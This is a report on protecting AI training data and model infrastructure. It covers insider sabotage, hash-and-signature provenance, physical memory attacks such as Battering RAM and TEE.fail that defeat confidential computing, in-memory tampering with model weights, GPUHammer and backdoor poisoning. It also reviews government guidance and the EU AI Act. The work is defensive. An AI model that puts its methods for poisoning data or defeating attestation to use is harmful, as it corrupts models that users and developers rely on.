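A case at Vituity, an American medical company, shows how quickly someone with privileged access can damage stored data. According to the US Department of Justice, a former employee used an administrative account in September 2022 to change a contractor's password. He then used the contractor's account to load dummy data into the live personnel system, overwriting real data for about 90% of current and former employees. The loss was at least $400,930. He no longer had permission to use the administrative account, so cancelling his access when he left should have stopped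 him. But a current employee could have done the same. Although the personnel system wasn't an AI system, dummy records in a training dataset would have gone into the next model.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval means that a change to training data takes effect only after someone other than its author has approved it. The system shows the second person which records the change would add, delete or alter. If that person agrees, both sign the new version, and the training system rejects any version without two valid signatures. The same rule has to cover the code that loads the data, since a saboteur could change that instead, and the administrators who could switch the check off.

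Requiring approval for every change would slow research badly, since engineers may alter experimental code many times a day. A company can let them change their own copies freely and require approval only for changes to shared datasets, shared code and the data for a model it plans to release. The intern's alleged attack on colleagues' training runs also suggests a simpler precaution, preventing one researcher's account from changing another's run.

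In a large pretraining dataset, reading a sample would almost never reveal the poison. If an insider hides 250 poisoned documents among 260 million and the approver reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing even one is:

1,000 × 250 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

For pretraining data, the approver should therefore check where each batch came from, who prepared it and whether its hash matches the supplier's. Reading the examples is more useful for fine-tuning data. If 50 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, an approver who reads 60 at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one, though they still have to recognise that it is poisoned.

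This control does little against theft like Ding's. A company could require approval for bulk downloads, but an employee could avoid that by copying a few pages at a time into a notes program.

Two people can also collude, or one can approve the other's work without looking. Ding's former intern scanned his badge because he asked her to, and an intern might approve a senior engineer's data change just as readily. The system should therefore choose an approver from another team, preferably someone whose career doesn't depend on the person making the change.

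## Physical access to the machines: attacks on memory and hardware

Approvals, hashes and permissions depend on software, which protects data only if the machine running it can be trusted. Someone with physical access to the machine can remove a drive, attach a device or alter the code that runs before any security check starts. In 2025, research teams showed that cheap hardware could defeat even confidential computing, a technology that chipmakers sell to protect data from the people who run the machine.

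### What someone in the server room can do

The simplest attack is to carry the data out. NIST's figure of 11 trillion tokens for a very large language model, at roughly four bytes of text per token, comes to:

11 trillion × 4 bytes = 44 terabytes

Sending that much data over a one-gigabit connection would take about four days, and the security team might notice the traffic. The largest solid-state drives hold more than 100 terabytes and fit in a coat pocket. Data centres usually spread a dataset across many drives, so a thief who takes one gets only part of it, but that part may include thousands of complete medical records. A backup drive may hold the whole dataset.

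| Action | What the attacker gains | Main protection | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a drive | Time to read the data elsewhere | Encryption of stored data | Drives whose key leaves with them |
| Tapping a network cable | A copy of data in transit | Encryption of the connection | Which machines communicate, and how much |
| Attaching a device to a server | Access to data in memory | Memory encryption, limits on what devices can reach | Memory, if the device defeats the encryption |
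| Altering firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a component | Control that can survive a reinstalled operating system | Signed firmware, checks at start-up | Machines with flaws in those checks |

Encrypting stored data makes a stolen drive useless unless the thief also gets the key, so the key has to be kept somewhere else, such as on a separate key server. If a machine keeps the key in a chip on its own motherboard and unlocks the drive automatically at start-up, as some do, a thief who takes the whole machine also gets the key. Encryption doesn't stop anyone from destroying data, and ordinary disk encryption doesn't reliably reveal that someone has altered part of a drive or restored an old copy. Checking the data against hashes stored on another machine can reveal both kinds of change.

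### Old drives

Discarded drives can expose data without being stolen. In 2022 the brokerage arm of the bank Morgan Stanley agreed to pay $35 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The firm had hired a moving company to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, though the company had no experience in destroying data. The movers sold the equipment, and some of it reached an internet auction site with customers' data still on it. The firm also lost track of 42 servers during a separate project to replace office equipment. That equipment could encrypt its data, but the firm had left the encryption off for years.

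If the firm had encrypted the drives from the start, it could have made them unreadable by destroying every copy of the keys, one of the disposal methods NSA recommends. For unencrypted drives, an organisation needs to check a list of serial numbers against a destruction record for each drive. The list should include failed drives, because a laboratory may be able to read a drive that no longer works in a server.

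### How confidential computing works

A running server has to hold the decryption key because a program can't train on encrypted data. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can normally copy the server's memory and read the data the program is using. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor.

The data's owner also needs to know what is running on the remote machine before sending it anything. When a protected program starts, the processor hashes its code and produces an attestation, a statement of that hash signed with a key unique to the chip. The owner checks the signature and the hash, then sends the decryption key. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attestation is the owner's evidence that the machine ran the owner's code.

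Intel sells this protection as SGX, which covers part of a program, and TDX, which covers a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others). AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers one for its graphics processors. A hospital could use such a system to let an AI company train on patient records in a rented data centre without letting the centre's administrators read the records.

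Large training runs are harder to protect because they use many processors at once. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists the remaining work, including secure connections between the processors, protection for their memory and efficient attestation across a cluster. Confidential computing also does not protect against records that were false before they arrived, because the protected program will still train on them.

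### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Both attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. All data going to or from that module passes through the board in encrypted form. Neither attack breaks the encryption mathematically.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, uses a board that interferes with memory addresses. The board behaves normally while the server starts. Later it redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or restore an older version. On Intel SGX, the attack let the researchers read and write protected memory at will, according to Intel (2025).

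*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reads memory traffic without altering it. The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. If a stretch of memory can hold only a few possible values, an attacker can learn the encrypted form of each and build a dictionary to translate them back. The team used this method to extract secret keys, including those that sign attestations. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, the same universities that produced TEE.fail, had built such a dictionary on older memory in an earlier attack called WireTap.

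| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4, the older standard | DDR5, used in newer servers |
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of the hardware | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access, plus control of the core of the operating system |

The cost and access figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, and the cost of TEE.fail comes from The Hacker News (2025). Money isn't the obstacle to such attacks, and BadRAM, an earlier attack from the KU Leuven team, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM works because of how the hardware is designed.

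Newer memory can still be attacked. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack from September 2026 that replays stale encrypted data on DDR5 servers. The old data is genuine, so it decrypts correctly. During a training run, an attacker who also controlled the server might use a replay to restore records that the owner had corrected.

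A stolen attestation key does the most damage because an attacker can use it far from the machine it came from. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key in private and use the key to sign false attestations. A customer who accepts an attestation from any genuine chip might then send data to an unprotected machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that stolen keys also undermine the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors. Guards at an honest data centre can't prevent this, since the attacker never goes there. The customer also needs a list of which chips are in which guarded buildings, so it can refuse all others.

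### Physical attacks lie outside the makers' guarantee

AMD acknowledges TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but plans no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

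The exclusion is reasonable from an engineering standpoint. Encryption that never repeats itself and detects replayed data needs extra memory and slows the machine, and most customers worry more about remote intruders. But the exclusion fits poorly with the main reason for buying the technology. The Hacker News (2025) describes customers who use the technology to protect data from the cloud provider itself. Because the provider owns the building, these customers still have to rely on its locks, cameras and hiring.

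Confidential computing reduces the number of people a customer has to trust. Without it, any administrator with enough privileges can read the data remotely. To get around it with TEE.fail, attackers must both open the server and control its operating system. A provider can make that harder by denying administrative accounts to technicians who enter the server room and keeping administrators out of the room. A technician could still carry out the attack with help from an administrator or a remote intruder.

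### Eclypsium's warning about model weights

An attacker who can write to memory can also change a finished model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced a demonstration of this, carried out with Nvidia. Operators usually verify a model's file when they load it. A component with enough privileges can change the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, after that check, according to a passage from Eclypsium's full report, *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The passage describes the result as an "integrity gap" between the file and the running model.

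The demonstrations support some of Eclypsium's claims better than others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Changing weights remotely made a model rate a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as more likely | Demonstrated |
| A tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home | Demonstrated |
| The same kind of attack could work on other makers' hardware | Inferred from an attack on an Nvidia platform |
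| A subtle change could make a model write insecure code | Inferred |
| Governments could target particular users this way | Inferred |

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes both demonstrations and adds that such an attack can take less than a minute. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the insecure-code example as a possibility.

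*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the attack requires certain protections to be off and the attacker to have access to one of two components. These are the data processing unit (DPU), a card that handles the server's network and storage traffic, and the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets staff manage the server remotely. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. This is largely consistent with Eclypsium's statement that the protections work only if operators configure them properly. The size of the risk therefore depends on how many operators leave them off.

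Eclypsium also profits from concern about hardware. Its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that compares firmware with a database of 15 million known good versions. This is a reason to be cautious about the company's predictions of how common such attacks will become, but less of a reason to doubt the demonstrations. Nvidia took part in the work, and two independent experts consulted by CNN found the results credible.

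Other research makes the route plausible. Lyakhov and Michael of Eclypsium bypassed the start-up check on an Nvidia DPU, installed hidden code on it and used the card to attack the memory of its host server. Nvidia's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in widely used BMC firmware. In 2025, CISA added a BMC flaw for the first time to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (Eclypsium, 2025).

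A BMC is a small computer with its own operating system and network address, as TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) explains. An attacker may be able to reach one without entering the building. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* cites scans that found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. The sensible precaution is to put BMCs on a separate network that only maintenance staff can use, and to control who can plug into that network on site.

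### Changed weights and poisoned data

Changing the weights of a running model can produce the same wrong answer as data poisoning, but the repair is different.

| | Poisoned training data | Weights changed in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the attack | Before or during training | While the finished model runs |
| State of the training data | Contains the poison | Can be entirely clean |
| People affected | Everyone who uses the model | Users of the tampered machines |
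| Repair | Remove the poison and perhaps retrain | Remove the attacker's access and reload the model |

Checking the hash of the stored model file can't distinguish poisoning from memory tampering, because the hash matches in both cases. With poisoning, the developer recorded the hash after the model had already learned the bad behaviour, and with memory tampering, the file never changed. A better test is to load the same file on a trusted machine and ask both copies the same questions under the same settings. If only the copy on the suspect machine gives the strange answer, that machine is the more likely cause.

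Very small changes to memory can matter. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, in which a program accesses a graphics processor's memory in a way that causes electrical interference and flips a bit in a neighbouring region. The target was a bit in the exponent of a weight, the part of a number that sets its scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 gives:

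0.5 × 2¹⁶ = 32,768

One weight that large can dominate the calculations around it. GPUHammer runs as ordinary software on a shared processor, so physical locks don't stop it, but memory that detects and corrects single-bit errors usually does. GPUHammer is also less precise than Eclypsium's attack, which moved answers in a chosen direction.

The distinction is less clear if the tampering happens during training. An attacker who alters training examples in memory after the hash check changes what the model learns, as a sabotaged loading program would. Reloading the model wouldn't repair it, because the saved file would contain the damage.

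### Graded levels of protection

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels based on the attackers each should withstand. Few organisations need to defend a server room against a foreign intelligence agency. The report covers 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists unauthorised physical access among the report's categories of attack.

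The last column below is based on what each group of attackers could plausibly do in person; it is not RAND's checklist. Each level also needs the measures listed above it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Physical measures that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Locked rooms, encrypted laptops and drives |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Badge-controlled doors, visitor logs, supervised disposal of drives |
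| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Locked server cages, cameras, two people present for repairs |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Searches for devices at the door, seals on servers, inspection after every repair |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Checks on parts before delivery, shielding against stray signals, purpose-built sites |

By this reasoning, an interposer becomes a serious concern at SL3, because an insider could afford one and might have a reason to be near the server. For any room that relies on confidential computing, searches and inspections would then be worth adding earlier than the table suggests.

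RAND wrote its security levels for model weights, and they apply only partly to training data. The report recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold weights. At 100 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 440 days to remove the 44-terabyte dataset, but only seconds to remove a fine-tuning set of a few megabytes. A limit on outgoing data also would not stop an attacker from adding 250 poisoned documents.

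*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) extends the scheme by turning its highest level, SL5, into 43 controls, to be in place by 2028 or 2029. It starts with facilities, hardware and workforce because these take years to prepare. A company can't quickly add shielding to a finished building, for example. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to know-how, such as training methods. It counts 44 attack methods and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of this knowledge. Grading guides like Mercor's are closer to this kind of knowledge than to a file of weights, so protecting them also means securing meeting rooms and desks.

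### Joining the building's records to the release of keys

Installing an interposer leaves traces, mostly outside the protected program. Someone has to enter the room, shut the server down, open it and restart it. As with a stolen drive, the door record and the outage each look routine on their own, especially if the insider's job is to repair servers.

An organisation can use those records before it entrusts a machine with data. Its key server would release a decryption key only if the attestation is valid, the chip is on the list of machines in that building, and nobody has opened the server since its last inspection. Cybersecurity staff can verify the attestation, which guards can't, but they depend on the people who run the building for the list and for reports of opened servers. A dataset maintainer can switch on hash checks without consulting a guard, but this check needs both groups,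 which makes it the strongest technical case for planning physical and cyber protection together.

The inspections cost time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers and technicians open each one on average every two years:

10,000 / 2 / 365 ≈ 14 servers a day

At ten minutes each, inspecting the machines takes a little over two hours a day. A large operator can spare that much staff time, and would need less if only the machines that handle sensitive data were inspected. However, an inspector can miss a small device, and a device installed before delivery would already be there at the first inspection. Buying from several suppliers and comparing new servers with a known good one would help with the second problem.

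Customers who rent their machines can't inspect them, but they can ask the provider to identify its chips, log every opening of a server and let an outside auditor compare the logs with the repair records. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to protect the physical infrastructure behind them, which gives those developers a reason to put these terms in their contracts.

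## Government rules for AI data: the 2025 joint guidance and the EU AI Act

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a detailed but voluntary guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. The European Union's AI Act is binding and carries fines, but it contains much less detail on how to protect data.

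### Whom the guidance addresses

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Australian edition (ASD's ACSC, 2025) is marked for large organisations, infrastructure operators and government.

Many of these readers buy a finished model and never see its pretraining data. The agencies advise them to get assurances from the model's developer, and to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate that the training data contains nothing known to be compromised. The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a developer who never checked for poisoned data could sign it truthfully.

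### Three areas of risk

The guidance covers three areas. The first is the data supply chain, which includes the risks of using data that someone else collected, such as the attacks using expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits. The second is maliciously modified data, which covers poisoning, though the agencies also include some faults that aren't malicious, such as duplicates and missing descriptions of the data. The third is data drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, so the model becomes less accurate even without an attack. For example, an antivirus model gets worse as new kinds of malware appear.

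Drift and poisoning can look alike. The agencies' rule for telling them apart is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule is unreliable in both directions. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be abrupt but not an attack. A backdoor may not lower accuracy at all, as in Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, so steady accuracy doesn't show that the data is clean. A sudden drop in accuracy is still a good reason to investigate.

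### What the agencies recommend at each stage

The guidance lists ten general practices and adds specific measures for each risk. The table sorts the main ones by the stage of the data pipeline where staff would apply them.

| Stage | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
| Collection | Prefer authoritative sources; check hashes when downloading; trust web-crawled items only if many sites agree |
| Cleaning and labelling | Remove anomalies and near-duplicates; check that descriptions of the data are complete; save each lasting edit as a new version |
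| Storage | Sort data by sensitivity; encrypt it; limit access; keep a signed record of changes |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Verify the record before each run; process data in secure enclaves; mask personal details |
| Use after release | Treat new data and user feedback as strictly as training data; watch for drift |
| Disposal | Erase drives before reusing or retiring them |

None of the ten practices mentions backups. The agencies advise organisations that can't afford proper checks on web-crawled data not to use it until better safeguards exist. That would stop most small developers from using such data, and probably few will comply.

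Later experiments have weakened the case for some of the advice. The agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but say this works only if the poisoned examples are few. Souly and colleagues' results, published later in 2025, suggest that this dilution does little against backdoors, though it may still help against general damage to a model.

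The agencies also recommend combining several models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. This works if each model trains on separate data, as in Levine and Feizi's voting method. Ten models trained on the same poisoned file could all learn the same backdoor, in which case voting would not block it.

Some of the privacy measures make poisoning harder to find. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. That protects the records from theft, but the team running the project can't inspect them for planted examples. The agencies recommend the technique for privacy and warn about the computing power it requires, but they don't discuss this conflict.

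They call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods.

### One file, from delivery to training

The agencies are more definite about hashes, signatures and logs. Suppose a medical software company buys a file of 20,000 X-ray reports, each labelled "urgent" or "routine", to fine-tune a model that decides which reports a doctor reads first.

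#### Compute the hash

The supplier runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25.

An altered file would pass the check only if it had the same hash as the original. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, so an attacker can't find a match by trial and error. Hashing takes the defender little computation. At one gigabyte a second, one machine would hash even a 44-terabyte pretraining dataset in about 12 hours, and several machines sharing the work would take less time.

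#### Sign it

A hash alone doesn't show who computed it, so the supplier uses a pair of linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it gives out. Its software uses the private key to produce a signature for the hash, and the software company uses the public key to check the signature.

The company also needs to know that the public key belongs to the supplier, since an impostor could send a false file with a matching key. The agencies recommend using a trusted certificate authority, an organisation that confirms who owns a key. They also recommend signature methods designed to withstand future quantum computers, and cite two that NIST standardised in 2024.

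#### Record it in a log

The company enters the hash and signature in a log that staff can add to but can't rewrite. An engineer then removes 300 duplicate reports, and a radiologist corrects 40 labels. Each change produces a new version with its own log entry.

| Entry | Change | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery of 20,000 reports | Supplier |
| 2 | Removal of 300 duplicates | Engineer |
| 3 | Correction of 40 labels | Radiologist |

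One common way to protect such a log is to give each entry a code that depends on the entry before it:

codeₙ = hash(codeₙ₋₁, file hashₙ, signerₙ, dateₙ)

If someone later alters entry 1, its code changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 2. But an administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every code. The agencies want a log that no single party can alter unnoticed, so the company should also give a copy of the latest code to an outside party, such as its auditor.

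A permanent log seems to conflict with the need to delete old data, which the agencies acknowledge. The company can avoid most of this conflict by keeping only hashes in the log. It can then delete a file of patient reports and still have a record that the file existed.

#### Check it before training

Just before training starts, the company's software hashes the file again and compares the result with entry 3. It also verifies the signatures and the chain of codes. If the database fails its check, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

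### What a successful check proves

A match proves that the file is the one the radiologist signed. It doesn't prove that the reports are genuine or the labels correct.

| Tampering | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes labels in the stored file | The hash doesn't match |
| An intruder replaces the file and its hash | The signature fails |
| The supplier's employee plants 50 false reports before delivery | Everything passes |
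| The engineer adds 50 false reports and signs the new version | Everything passes, but the log names the engineer |
| An intruder steals the radiologist's private key and signs a false version | Everything passes under the radiologist's name |
| A saboteur alters the program that loads the file | Everything passes, but the model trains on different data |

The log is still useful when the check misses the poison. If doctors later find that the model marks any report mentioning a certain clinic as routine, the company can retrain on older versions of the data to find when the fault appeared. It could search 1,000 versions with about ten training runs (2¹⁰ = 1,024) by testing the middle version first and halving the range each time. The company could afford this for a small fine-tuning file but not for pretraining. The search also works only if someone has noticed the bad behaviour and it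 appears reliably in models retrained on the poisoned data.

### Little about physical protection

Three of the ten practices involve hardware: certified storage devices, secure enclaves and drive erasure. The agencies warn about insider threats but don't recommend vetting staff, locking server rooms, supervising repairs or keeping an inventory of drives.

The advice on storage devices is partly physical, because the level of the certification standard that the agencies single out requires protection against someone opening the device. The advice on enclaves, a form of confidential computing, is less sound since the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks. The advice on erasing drives covers only "functional" drives, not failed ones.

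The agencies do refer readers to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which has chapters on physical and personnel security. Organisations that already follow the catalogue don't need the AI guidance to repeat it. But a data engineer who reads only the AI guidance would learn a lot about digital signatures and almost nothing about the risk of a colleague stealing a backup drive.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

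The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are high-risk because of how they are used. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning. It also covers poisoned pretrained components, so a company can't ignore tampering in a model it bought and fine-tuned.

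The article doesn't name any technique. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the duty is proportionate to the risks and circumstances. This is sensible, since a lender that trains on its own records faces different threats from a company that trains on the open web. But neither can tell from the text whether checking hashes would be enough.

Article 15 is also unclear about insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't obviously describe an employee like the ByteDance intern. Its sentence on data poisoning doesn't limit who the attacker might be, so it probably covers employees.

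Companies also often can't tell an attack from an accident. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine-learning researchers study unwanted changes in a model's output from both causes under the name "robustness", but Article 15 of the Act deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. A company that finds 50 wrong labels may not know which paragraph applies, so the safest course is to use the same checks for both.

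Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the missing detail, and companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply. The standards are late, which is partly why the EU has postponed the duty.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's dates for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers fast-tracked the change so that it would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. It took effect on 27 July. The dates for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, did not change. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the amended text, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains when enforcement begins.

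| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 55, models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Start of the Commission's enforcement for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

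Article 15 is therefore not yet binding in December 2026. Even after the new dates, systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Union's explanation of this exemption doesn't address retraining. This omission is serious because retraining on poisoned data can corrupt a product whose design hasn't changed.

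The amendment also confirms that a system meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The explanatory text limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. A declaration that covers passwords and software updates but not the training data shouldn't qualify.

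### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can fall into this group by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its "physical infrastructure", and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Protecting buildings and machines is therefore a legal duty under the Act, whereas the joint guidance barely mentions it.

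Article 55 does not mention training data, but Recital 115 suggests that developers secure "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" with both cyber and physical access controls. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. For high-risk systems, the corresponding recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu says only that providers should consider the underlying computer infrastructure "as appropriate".

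### The code of practice

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show how they meet Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The table summarises the security measures in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

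| Area | Main commitments | Protection for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Multi-factor login, software updates, rules for removable drives | Indirect |
| Unreleased model parameters | A register of every copy, encryption, confidential computing where appropriate, restricted data centres | Only for data kept on the same machines or sites |
| Access to parameters | Approval for each person and program, reviewed at least every six months | None |
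| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolation of models | One line: check the data for signs of tampering |
| Assurance | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, staff integrity tests, monitoring | Indirect |

The code's physical measures are stronger than any in the joint guidance. Developers who sign the code agree to admit only necessary staff to data centres and to inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices. A careful inspection could find an interposer like the one used in TEE.fail. *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*, an article in Security Management, emphasises that the code covers cyber security, physical security and insider threats together.

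The measures for training data are much weaker. The code doesn't specify how to check for tampering or require hashes, signatures or a record of provenance. Its background checks cover employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased parameters or the systems that control them. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples at home may not have that access, and so may never be checked.

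The code also asks developers to name the attackers they intend to withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Most attacks on training data, such as buying expired domains, need far fewer resources.

A model is exempt from all these security commitments if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but much less sense for poisoning. A weaker model may still have millions of users, and a backdoor can harm them even if a more capable model is available to download. The commitments also end once a developer publishes the model's parameters, although publication doesn't stop someone from altering the official copy.

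Developers can replace any listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same aim, as long as they justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office. This flexibility is reasonable for firms with unusual systems, but the report doesn't have to be public, so outsiders may never learn which measures a developer dropped.

Signing the code gives a developer limited legal protection. According to the European Union's 2026 amendment, such codes don't create a presumption of compliance. A developer that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting it.

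### Voluntary advice or a binding duty?

Voluntary advice can be specific because nobody is fined for not following it. The agencies that issued the 2025 joint guidance could recommend signing every dataset without working out exceptions for every kind of company. But they can't enforce the advice, and organisations tend to skip advice that takes money or effort to follow, as many dataset makers and users did with hash checks.

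A legal duty changes the calculation. According to Security Management, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion:

€10,000,000,000 × 0.03 = €300 million

The 2026 amendment adds daily penalties for companies that obstruct the AI Office or ignore its orders, for systems under the office's direct supervision. At the maximum of 5% of average daily turnover, the same company would pay:

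€10,000,000,000 / 365 × 0.05 ≈ €1.4 million a day

The office can also inspect business premises and order a company to preserve data. In a poisoning case, the evidence may be in old versions of a dataset that the company would otherwise delete.

Fines work less well when the duty is vague. A company can argue that hashes weren't "appropriate" for its data, and an inspector would have trouble proving otherwise. The EU also concedes that complying has been a heavier burden than it expected, because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. Postponing the rules reduced that burden but left people exposed for longer to systems whose providers had no specific legal duty to prevent poisoning.

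Neither approach puts much direct pressure on data suppliers. The AI Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools or services to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. The 2026 amendment lets authorities fine companies that fail to do so. A labelling company probably counts as a service supplier, but the rule exempts most free and open-source components, and it doesn't apply to contracts for general-purpose models like those Mercor's customers build.

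Without waiting for lawmakers, a developer can use its contract to require a data supplier to sign every delivery, record who wrote and changed each example, and report a breach within a day. The contract should also specify who pays for retraining if the data turns out to be poisoned, because a supplier that would have to pay has a reason to check the data before signing it.

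## Converged security programmes: the CISA model applied to AI data

The joint guidance leaves out most physical and personnel controls, but CISA, one of the agencies that issued it, had already published the Cybersecurity and Physical Security Convergence Action Guide in January 2021 to help physical and cyber security teams work together. That guide is meant for operators of critical infrastructure, so a company that trains AI models has to adapt it.

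### CISA's case against separate teams

Megan Knodell, who led CISA's convergence programme, told the security managers' association ASIS International that physical and cyber security departments that work separately lack a complete view of the threats, so attacks are more likely to succeed. CISA expects formal collaboration to help the departments share information, spot risks that are both physical and digital, agree on policies and respond to incidents.

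According to WaterISAC, the guide rests on communication, coordination and collaboration. A server repair shows how the three could differ in practice. If the teams communicate, the guards tell the cybersecurity team that a technician has arrived. If they coordinate, both teams know about the visit in advance, and engineers move the sensitive data to another machine before the technician arrives. If they collaborate, they inspect the repaired server together and decide whether it can hold sensitive data again.

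### Assessing the building and the data together

The Interagency Security Committee's *Security Convergence* (2022) offers US federal agencies a more detailed plan. The committee, which CISA chairs, sets security standards for non-military federal buildings. The paper's planning model has six parts: layered defences, risk management, organisational structure, culture, performance measurement and supply chains. The paper suggests that risk management may matter most, because agencies usually assess their buildings and computer systems through two unconnected procedures.

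One procedure gives each building a security level from 1 to 5, and the other rates each computer system as low, moderate or high risk. The committee proposes a nine-step procedure that bases protection on both the building's level and the harm that would follow if someone stole, altered or blocked the data inside.

A combined assessment could change how an AI developer protects its backups. Suppose the developer keeps backup drives in a small warehouse. An assessment of the building alone would probably rate it a low priority, since only two people work there and the public never visits. But a tampered backup could poison the developer's next model, so the combined assessment would give the company a reason to buy a better lock.

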